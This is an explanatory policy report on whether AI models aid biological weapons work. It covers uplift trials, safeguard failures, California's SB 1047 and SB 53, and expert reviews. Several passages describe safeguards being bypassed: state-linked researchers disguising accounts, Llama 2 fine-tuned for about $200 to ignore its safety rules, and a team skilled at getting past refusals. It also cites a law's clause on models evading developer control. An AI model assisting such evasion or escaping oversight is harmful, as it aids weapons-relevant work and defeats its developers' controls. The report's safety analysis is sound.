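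| A catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules | Helped develop both | Largely let it through |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and progress reports | Largely let it through |

Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified, though the operator of a service used in the first case was back within days. The company did not name the countries or institutions. It claimed that state-linked researchers were evading its controls to get help with work that could serve either medicine or weapons. It said the cases were not evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

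Some details are suspicious, including the military institute and an instruction to describe toxins vaguely in progress reports. The disguised accounts are weaker evidence, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in these countries and a scientist with peaceful aims would also have had to disguise their account. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

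Other people made claims that went beyond what Anthropic had established. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, attributed the activity to "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that scientists had used the models to develop such weapons.

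The cases do expose a weakness in the thresholds. Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were trained scientists, some of them working on new molecules. A filter that blocked them would also block people developing painkillers. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it had checked.

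### Who marks the test

Each company writes its own threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and can revise the rules. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirement by excluding theft by more kinds of insider. Anthropic (2026) describes this in its version history as a minor revision. The same history lists lapses that the company admitted in 2024, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and running others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

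A larger failure came to light in September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the record of what the filters flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations with one of its own models. Its staff then read 62 flagged transcripts that had not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests, plus 30 chosen at random from those tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. To its credit, Anthropic had disclosed the failure in its own risk report, but the public had to rely on the company's account of the damage.

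It is therefore fair to say that the companies assess their own models, but the charge that they did so leniently in 2025 is less persuasive. Anthropic tightened its safeguards after a result that was within its own threshold, and outside specialists did some of the testing for both companies. The harder case will be when a company badly needs to release a model and could interpret the test results either way.

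Anthropic now argues that "self-assessment is not enough". In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments legally require the largest developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. Independent evaluators would see the unredacted results and publish their own judgement. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic also set out ways for an agency to block unsafe models, but left legislators to choose the method.

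In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) proposed that governments settle more of this in advance by pairing specific warning signs with specific actions. For example, if a person without advanced training used AI to solve a laboratory problem that used to need an expert, that would trigger independent testing before release. The companies use the same if-then method, but under Panjabi's proposal they would no longer decide when a risk is serious.

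## The fights over open models and California's SB 1047

Until late 2023, accepting the claim that AI might help people make biological weapons required little of AI companies. They had made voluntary promises to the White House and were writing their own safety rules. That changed when researchers and legislators proposed holding developers responsible for the misuse of models whose weights they had published. People who built or relied on open models now had a strong reason to check the evidence for the claim, and they found much of it weak.

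### Llama 2 without its safeguards

In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues tested how an open model behaves once someone has removed its safeguards (*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*). The team included Kevin Esvelt, who had conceived the MIT classroom exercise. They asked 17 people from the Boston area, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, to each play a terrorist who was open about their intentions. Participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. The researchers chose that virus partly because people's immunity to its modern descendants would probably stop it from spreading.

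Participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest language model with public weights. The ordinary version almost always refused. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", had been further trained to ignore its safety rules, and it nearly always tried to answer. Nobody collected all the information on the researchers' checklist, though one person came very close. Invented facts and references wasted much of the participants' time.

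Gopal and colleagues were mainly interested in later models. They reasoned that a future model with perfect safeguards would refuse every dangerous request, just as Llama 2 refused openly malicious ones, but that publishing its weights would let anyone remove those safeguards. Removing Llama 2's had cost about $200, while renting the computers to train a model like it would cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million. They proposed making developers legally liable when misuse of released weights caused damage above a set level.

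The experiment is good evidence that safeguards on open models can be removed cheaply. It doesn't show how much the model helped participants, because the study had no comparison group using only a search engine. One of the researchers later agreed that such a group would have made the study more rigorous. The researcher also agreed that the paper did not establish a significant added risk from the open models available at the time, but stood by the prediction about future models.

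### Following the footnotes

Soon afterwards the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an attempt to trace every citation on biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper about open models. 1a3orn checked whether each source showed that a model could supply information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of this information was what stopped attackers.

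None of the sources was a controlled test that outsiders could check. Anthropic's warnings relied on data that nobody outside the company could see. Sandbrink's paper on language models and design tools was openly speculative. The only experiment on whether chatbots could help beginners was the MIT classroom exercise, which had no control group. Other policy papers cited it too, so a reader who saw a page of references could easily think many researchers had tested the claim.

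Some commenters thought the post attacked a position nobody held. The policy paper had not proposed banning existing open models, and stated in a footnote that it was not claiming they were already too risky. One commenter argued that a model able to speed up cancer research would probably help with weapons too. A supporter of open models accepted that AI would become useful for making weapons, but said the same of paper and electric light, and wanted evidence that AI helped weapon-makers more than it helped everyone else.

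1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the groups involved, and suspected it of paying for research that could only reach one conclusion. This accusation is weaker than the citation check, because RAND had also taken Open Philanthropy's money for biosecurity work, and within three months it published a result that open-model supporters quoted for the rest of the year.

### Two trials and a disputed null result

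*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported RAND's trial, in which twelve teams of three played attackers in four invented scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

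Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Mouton and colleagues added three more teams, all with chatbots, to one scenario. The two with little knowledge of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting past chatbots' refusals and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, but mostly because its members read scientific papers carefully. Fewer specialists had marked its plan, and the plan had not gone through the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

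OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) followed days later. It reported a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half had both the internet and GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five research tasks covering different stages of making a biological weapon, in a session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had tested Claude, wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

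GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and called the effect "at most a mild uplift". But it said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without a correction for multiple comparisons.

The correction holds each test to a stricter standard, because a researcher who runs 20 tests can expect one to look significant by luck. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have applied it, because the study had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He noted that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by luck one time in 32 if the tasks were like coin flips. He also noted that four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored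 at least 8 on one late-stage task, compared with one of the 25 without it.

Marcus was right about the main test, and OpenAI acknowledged that in a safety study, missing a real danger is a greater concern than raising a false alarm. His other figures are weaker because the same people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent, and a split of at least four to one in the model's favour would occur by chance about one time in six.

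Neither trial could show that chatbots had no effect. RAND's figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, which would be substantial for plans averaging 3.5. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations had overstated their results, since they had tested planning and finding information but not making a weapon. RAND's announcement said that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack, but the report limited the finding to existing models.

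The two studies also differed in whether the model refused requests. RAND's teams often met refusals, and one gave up and "defaulted to using Google". OpenAI gave the biologists in its study a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, which is closer to an open model with its safeguards removed. The biologists gained more than the non-experts, but only they had this version, so it is impossible to tell whether the larger gain came from their training or from the missing safeguards.

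### From marginal risk to federal advice

In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the demand for a comparison into a checklist. Anyone claiming that open models make some kind of misuse worse should:

1. identify the attackers and their method;
2. describe the risk that already exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
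4. show what open models add;
5. consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six-step framework to seven studies of different dangers and found six of them incomplete. Gopal and colleagues' paper left out four of the steps, including the evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues said the omissions did not make the studies wrong, but meant they were insufficient to show that open models increase the danger.

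Several of the 25 contributors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. But the paper still found, using its checklist, that open models added considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, for which there was already plenty of evidence of harm. The checklist's weakness is that this kind of evidence usually comes from models that people can already download and nobody can recall.

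The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, addressed that difficulty in a report on open-weight models that President Biden's 2023 order had called for. The agency received 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in July, counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from open models already in circulation.

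By that standard, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It said that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift for CBRN weapons over information on the internet. The trials did not support so strong a claim, since RAND and OpenAI had found no clear effect but had not ruled one out.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and keep the option of restricting some models later. As one warning sign, it proposes tracking how long open models take to match the best closed ones, so that officials could use tests of closed models to predict what would soon be freely available. The plan was sensible for the models of 2024, but it depended on officials noticing a dangerous capability before somebody released an open model that had it. NTIA admitted that the evidence might come only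 after a release.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California was meanwhile considering a bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), is better known as SB 1047.

The bill was built around "critical harm", which it defined as any of four things that a covered model caused or "materially enabled":

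- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties";
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from an AI model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

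The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This gave the bill a marginal-risk test, and one that favored developers. The definition might not have covered harm from a chatbot that merely gathered public facts and explained them clearly, which is much of what Gopal's participants valued.

Until 2027, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered new versions of those models if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The 10^26 threshold matched the one in President Biden's order. Meta's largest open model that summer, Llama 3.1, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below that threshold.

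The bill would have required developers of covered models to write a safety plan, protect the weights from theft, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and test before release whether a model could cause critical harm. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, undergo yearly outside audits. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeated violation.

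The bill's rule on altered copies created the difficulty for open models. If someone spent less than $10 million modifying a covered model, the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care over the result. The $200 alteration in the Llama 2 experiment would have fallen far below that limit. Wiener could fairly say that the bill did not ban open models, but a developer that took Gopal and colleagues' findings seriously would have struggled to explain what reasonable care meant for a model whose safeguards anyone could remove.

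### How the bill changed

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Many of those companies disagreed, and legislators amended the bill repeatedly, including five times between early June and late August, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows.

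The spring versions were stricter. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, describes a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models. Early drafts also would have exempted a model from most other duties if its developer made a "positive safety determination", a finding that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. Under an April draft from the California Legislature, developers no longer had to consider making this determination but were allowed to, and later versions dropped it.

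| Subject | Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A smaller Board of Frontier Models |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | No perjury penalty |
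| Penalties before any harm | Broadly available | Only for an imminent threat to public safety |

Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

### Who fought over it

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of SB 1047's sponsors. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who called the decision a tough one. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies told Newsom that the most powerful models might soon cause severe harm, and their first example was wider access to biological weapons.

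OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's Jason Kwon argued that national security was a federal matter and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. He also cited support from Andrew Weber, who had run the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes and worried about adversaries stealing powerful models.

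Other opponents questioned the evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected misinformation, discrimination and faked sexual images. She and seven other House Democrats from the state urged Newsom to veto it. One of them, Anna Eshoo, had proposed a year earlier to make every DNA seller screen its orders. A member of Congress could take the biological danger seriously and still think it was better to regulate DNA sellers than AI developers.

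Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they couldn't foresee and would deprive universities of open models. No open model was yet large enough for the bill to cover, so her concern about universities applied to future releases.

Both sides claimed more than the weapons evidence supported. Supporters had no controlled trial showing that a model enabled a beginner to make a weapon. Opponents treated two small trials of 2023 models as if they showed what would happen with models costing more than $100 million, most of which did not exist yet. Supporters had the better argument about when to act, because requiring developers to test models before release is a way to get the missing evidence. Their case for holding developers responsible for altered copies of their models was weaker, because that responsibility would have burdened them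 before anyone had that evidence.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied the same strict standards to a large model's basic functions as to its riskiest uses, and took no account of whether the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. The same day, he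 announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop them.

The point about smaller models was valid for biology, since SB 1047 lacked the separate, lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models. But that was a reason to add a second threshold rather than leave the largest models without any. Newsom's demand for evidence was also hard to reconcile with his veto, since the bill would have required the companies to produce some. California adopted a lighter law, SB 53, a year later.

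### The evidence after the veto

Later research initially favoured the bill's opponents. In December 2024 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, whose contributors included staff of the model developers Cohere and Mistral AI, reviewed studies of chatbots and biological design tools and concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears. That was a fair reading of the published trials, but the models soon changed. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its "High" level of biological risk. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the British institute's planning study and the trial by Zhang and colleagues all found large gains on written or computer-based work. Opponents can therefore no longer say that models offer nothing beyond a search engine.

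Supporters of the bill still lack the evidence they most needed, because the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for beginners. The danger may also come from AI agents using specialised biological tools, which SB 1047 mostly did not cover. Most of them are already open and cost far less than $100 million to train. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that agents would soon run whole sets of these tools for their users and explain the results in plain language.

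## What commissions and academies concluded

SB 1047 would have left out most biological design tools, but President Biden's 2023 order had already called for a study of them. That study, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, came out in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the order. A commission created by Congress reported in April 2025, and an international group of experts published assessments in January 2025 and February 2026. The three groups' findings can seem contradictory, mainly because the groups studied different kinds of AI.

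### The National Academies on design tools

The National Academies are private institutions that advise the US government on science. Their committee examined how far AI models trained on biological data could help someone design an agent capable of causing an epidemic. It left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, except to consider how they might one day operate biological tools for a user. The Defense Department helped pay for the study, and the academies' boards on life sciences, computing and arms control were responsible for it.

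The committee reviewed published research and held three public meetings between August and October 2024. Its members saw no classified information, and the National Academies did not present the result as a threat assessment. It gave separate answers for three tasks:

- **Designing a toxin or another single molecule.** Existing tools could do this, and some of the designs might get past DNA screening. The harm would probably stay local.
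- **Making a known pathogen more harmful.** Tools might predict a few relevant features, but scientists had too little data, and the biology involved too many interacting parts.
- **Designing a new virus.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

AI helped mostly with ideas and designs. People still had to produce and test the designs, although the committee thought better automated laboratories could make that easier.

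The main safety recommendation was an "if-then" strategy, structured like the companies' frameworks but triggered by data as well as by capabilities. A model can't learn a pattern that its training data don't contain, so a new dataset gives early warning of what models may soon do. For example, if scientists clearly linked viruses' genetic sequences to disease severity, officials would start testing whether models could predict or design that severity. The committee wanted the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute to run this system. Data are a more sensible warning sign than the 2023 order's compute threshold because Epoch AI had also found that data limited biological models more than compute did.

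The other six recommendations concerned research, medical defences and data. Several asked the government to create or maintain large public collections of biological data that AI models could learn from, although the committee had identified scarce data as an obstacle to dangerous designs. The committee suggested weighing the risks against the benefits, but none of its recommendations named data that should stay restricted.

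People could quote the study as reassurance or as a warning. The academies' own announcement, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), put the benefits in the headline. A committee member wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian."

The finding about viruses was out of date within a year, when researchers used a biological model to generate the modified virus that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The committee had said that a model able to "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" should prompt an assessment of the weapons risk, and the experiment came close enough to justify one. The virus infects bacteria, so the experiment did not show that AI could design a virus capable of causing a human pandemic.

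### A commission concerned with China

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in the defence authorisation act for 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Its members were legislators and outside experts, and its chair was Todd Young, one of the four senators who had run the AI Insight Forums. The commission held more than 1,800 consultations over two years. It also reviewed classified material, which the academies' committee did not.

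NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) concluded that China was close to dominating the field and that the United States had about three years to respond. It called for at least $15 billion over five years. AI mattered to the commissioners chiefly because it speeds up biotechnology. The biosecurity section does not estimate how much a chatbot or a design tool would help an attacker, so the report is poor evidence on either side of that argument. Some of its other warnings were speculative, including one about Chinese "super-soldiers with fused human and artificial intelligence".

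The commissioners had stronger evidence for what they said about the American government. Officials had taken 13 years to update the guidance on DNA screening and ten to modernise oversight of the riskiest pathogen research. Several agencies inspected the same laboratories and asked the same questions on different schedules, and many of them treated biosecurity as a side issue. The government didn't routinely check whether its rules worked. As a result, the commissioners wrote, it did not know how much safety the rules provided or how much research they prevented.

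The commissioners proposed a single body, probably in the Commerce Department, to enforce DNA screening, modernise the Federal Select Agent Program, license high-containment laboratories and pay for new safety tools. Scientists could report problems to it without being blamed. The commissioners saw Commerce's habit of promoting industry as an advantage, but it could equally be a weakness, because the new body would have to restrain some of the companies the rest of the department was trying to help.

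### The international report on chatbots

The governments at Bletchley Park had asked for a shared scientific review, and Yoshua Bengio chaired it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The countries listed include China but not the United States. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. They make no policy recommendations.

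The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contains the strongest early finding about chatbots from any of these groups. When evaluators compared plans for reproducing known biological threats, they preferred those from OpenAI's o1 model to those by experts with doctorates 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. The report's interim edition, from May 2024, had found that chatbots offered no significant improvement over what people could compile from the internet.

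These figures came from OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had not checked whether novices could use the plans. The model also left out important safety warnings, for example when an experiment would produce something explosive. Nobody had yet published a trial of beginners doing laboratory work with a chatbot's help, and the paper called the size of the real-world risk unclear.

They assessed design tools separately. One tool predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. Such predictions could help researchers prepare vaccines early, but they could also help someone look for a virus that evades immunity. A newer version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had raised accuracy on one kind of molecular interaction from 42% to 90%.

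None of this conflicts with the academies' findings. An attacker who wants to copy a known virus needs a good plan and laboratory skill, but no new design. In early 2025, chatbots could already help with the plan, but design tools could not yet invent a virus. The academies' study excluded chatbots, so it cannot show that they are harmless.

By 2026 the two kinds of AI had become harder to separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI agents could now run biological tools and laboratory equipment on plain-language instructions from a user, as Jonas Sandbrink had predicted in 2023. It cited a study that rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse. More than three-fifths of those were fully open source.

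The commissions and academies acknowledged that experts still disagreed about whether AI would mainly help trained people work faster or help beginners get started. They also noted that most evaluations examined one tool at a time, although an attacker could combine several, and that researchers had paid less attention to chemical weapons than to biological ones.

Both editions were soon out of date. A footnote in the biology chapter of the January 2025 edition directs readers to an update by Bengio on advances made since the text was finished. The biology section of the 2026 edition does not include the two trials with novices, by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, which appeared the same month.

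### Three later reports

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. The Future of Life Institute helped organise and fund the meeting. Participants distinguished chatbots from design tools much as Sandbrink had, and considered slow testing the main obstacle to good policy. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

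For example, the federation's own publication came out seven months after the meeting and reprinted a background paper that called AI's help to attackers "currently marginal". That paper relied on the RAND and OpenAI trials of 2023 models, although Anthropic had published its 2.53-fold result for Claude Opus 4 three weeks before the meeting.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel based at the Atlantic Council think tank, went much further in July 2026, making AI a priority in its plan for biodefence technology after a public meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. AI was the first addition to the plan since 2021, according to HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*. The panel's members include Anna Eshoo, who had proposed mandatory DNA screening in Congress, according to the Atlantic Council's *About the Commission*.

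The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) said that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape". It cited trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring a weapon with a chatbot's help. It did not mention Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which had found no clear benefit five months earlier. For design tools, it cited an experiment in which redesigned proteins escaped most DNA screening software. The January 2025 international report had described a similar result, but added that updated software could catch about 97% of such designs. The commission's case for spending on defences is sound, but its five-page document leaves out the evidence that would make the danger look smaller.

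In August 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a far longer study, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who had been President Biden's homeland security adviser, led it, and her advisers included RAND's Jason Matheny. The study argued that AI, cheaper DNA and laboratory automation were giving more people access to capabilities that only state programmes once had. It treated general AI models, biological tools, biological data and DNA screening as separate problems of prevention, then covered detecting an outbreak, tracing its source, responding and recovering.

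The title refers to the idea that an attack is less tempting if the target can limit the damage. That might deter a government that weighs what it could gain and lose. It would do less to deter the angry individual Dario Amodei fears, who may be satisfied with any number of deaths. But quick detection and treatment would still save lives if an attack happened anyway, and during natural epidemics.

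### Where the experts agree

| Body | Chatbots | Design tools | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies, March 2025 | Outside the study | Could design toxins but not a new virus | Watch data and capabilities for early signs of danger; invest in data and medical defences |
| NSCEB, April 2025 | No estimate in its biosecurity section | No estimate, but rules must adapt to them | Put biosecurity policy under one body |
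| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Wrote strong plans; value to novices uncertain | Improving quickly, with few safeguards | None |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | More evidence of help; effect on real attacks uncertain | Had generated a virus that infects bacteria | None |
| Federation of American Scientists, January 2026 | May lower barriers for beginners | May extend what experts can do | Test faster; build several layers of defence |
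| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026 | Give meaningful technical guidance | Can help designs evade screening | Invest in detection, testing and better screening |
| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, August 2026 | Spread biological knowledge | Lower barriers to misuse | Combine prevention with detection, response and recovery |

The advisory groups all wanted better DNA screening, and none thought a good design or plan was enough to make a weapon. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests, because the groups overlapped. NSCEB's *Workshop Background Reading* (2024) collects the commission's papers on AI and biology for a workshop at the academies, and commission officials later attended the federation's meeting.

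The academies' committee and the commission disagreed most clearly about data. The committee wanted more biological data in public collections, while the commission wanted to stop China from obtaining sensitive American data in bulk. Chinese scientists can use a public database too, so the government can't fully satisfy both.

The experts also differed in how sure they were. The federation concluded that many of the most serious dangers "remain speculative", whereas the biodefence panel wrote as if AI had already changed the threat. Part of the difference is that models improved in the 13 months between the federation's meeting and the publication of the panel's document. The rest comes from how much weight each group gave to written plans, which improve with every model, and to laboratory work, where the gains are much less certain.

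### What became of the advice

By January 2026, the biotechnology commission (NSCEB) counted 21 provisions in law that reflected its recommendations, and by August it counted 26 (NSCEB, 2026). White House actions included another nine recommendations. The tally covers all of biotechnology and includes partial matches, so it is weak evidence of the commission's influence on biosecurity. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which the commission lists as reflecting its advice, was still a bill that summer.

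The US government has acted faster on advice to promote biotechnology than on some of the advice to control it. The National Science Foundation announced $400 million for a national network of cloud laboratories that AI can program, which the commission had recommended. The government has not created the single biosecurity body. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described laboratory oversight as a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance.

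DNA screening has made the most progress. The White House's November 2026 policy directed NIST, part of the Commerce Department, to write standards for suppliers and their equipment, which is part of what the commission wanted. But so many groups had recommended screening over the years that nobody can credit the policy to a single report.

The academies' if-then strategy has met more obstacles. The US AI Safety Institute, which was supposed to help run it, became CAISI three months after the study came out. In December 2025, the biosecurity researcher Pannu (2025) was still asking Congress to give CAISI the authority to define which few biological models pose a risk to society.

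## How frontier AI laws define catastrophe

A legislature that regulates AI because of weapons has to decide how bad an outcome must be, and how much the model must contribute to it, before the law applies. In September 2025, California set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York adopted the same threshold, while the European Union did not set a numerical one.

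### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, whose central term is "catastrophic risk". A risk counts only if it meets three conditions:

- It is "foreseeable and material", and comes from a company developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model.
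- The model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to property losses above $1 billion, in a single incident.
- The model does one of three things. It gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

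The weapons clause is the only one written for a person who deliberately uses a model that follows instructions to do harm. The definition would include a sect that used a model to make nerve agent, but it might exclude a gang that closely directed the same model through a billion-dollar hack, because the cyberattack clause requires the model to act largely unsupervised.

In SB 53, "expert-level" describes the help a model gives, whoever receives it. The test in President Biden's 2023 order was whether a model lowered the barrier for non-experts, whereas SB 53 also covers help to a trained biologist who needs advice from another field. The legislature did not define the phrase, so companies will largely determine its meaning through their own tests.

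SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A more important exclusion covers information that people can already find in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This is a marginal-risk test with an unusual baseline, because a developer can cite a textbook in its defense but not a rival's chatbot, even a free one. The Commerce Department's 2024 report on open models, by contrast, included existing open models in its baseline. As with SB 1047, it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a chatbot that turns scattered public facts into a clear plan.

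The act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Like SB 1047, it leaves out most biological design tools. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law might then be needed.

Every developer of a covered model must publish basic facts about each new release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also:

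- publish a safety framework, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and follow it;
- summarise their risk assessments, and any outside evaluators' part in them, when they release a model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

Under SB 53, California does not set the thresholds or forbid the release of a dangerous model. FPF's *California's SB 53* lists a mandatory shutdown capability among the provisions of SB 1047 that legislators left out of SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 put the casualty line at 100 people and required outside audits from 2030. The final text lowers the casualty line and does not require audits.

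Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework, misses a report or makes a false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. This makes a company's voluntary promise enforceable, but the company can still change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Nothing in the law prohibited Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause in February 2026, when the act had been in force for a month.

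### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. That version set the threshold for catastrophe at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, News From The States reported. It would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

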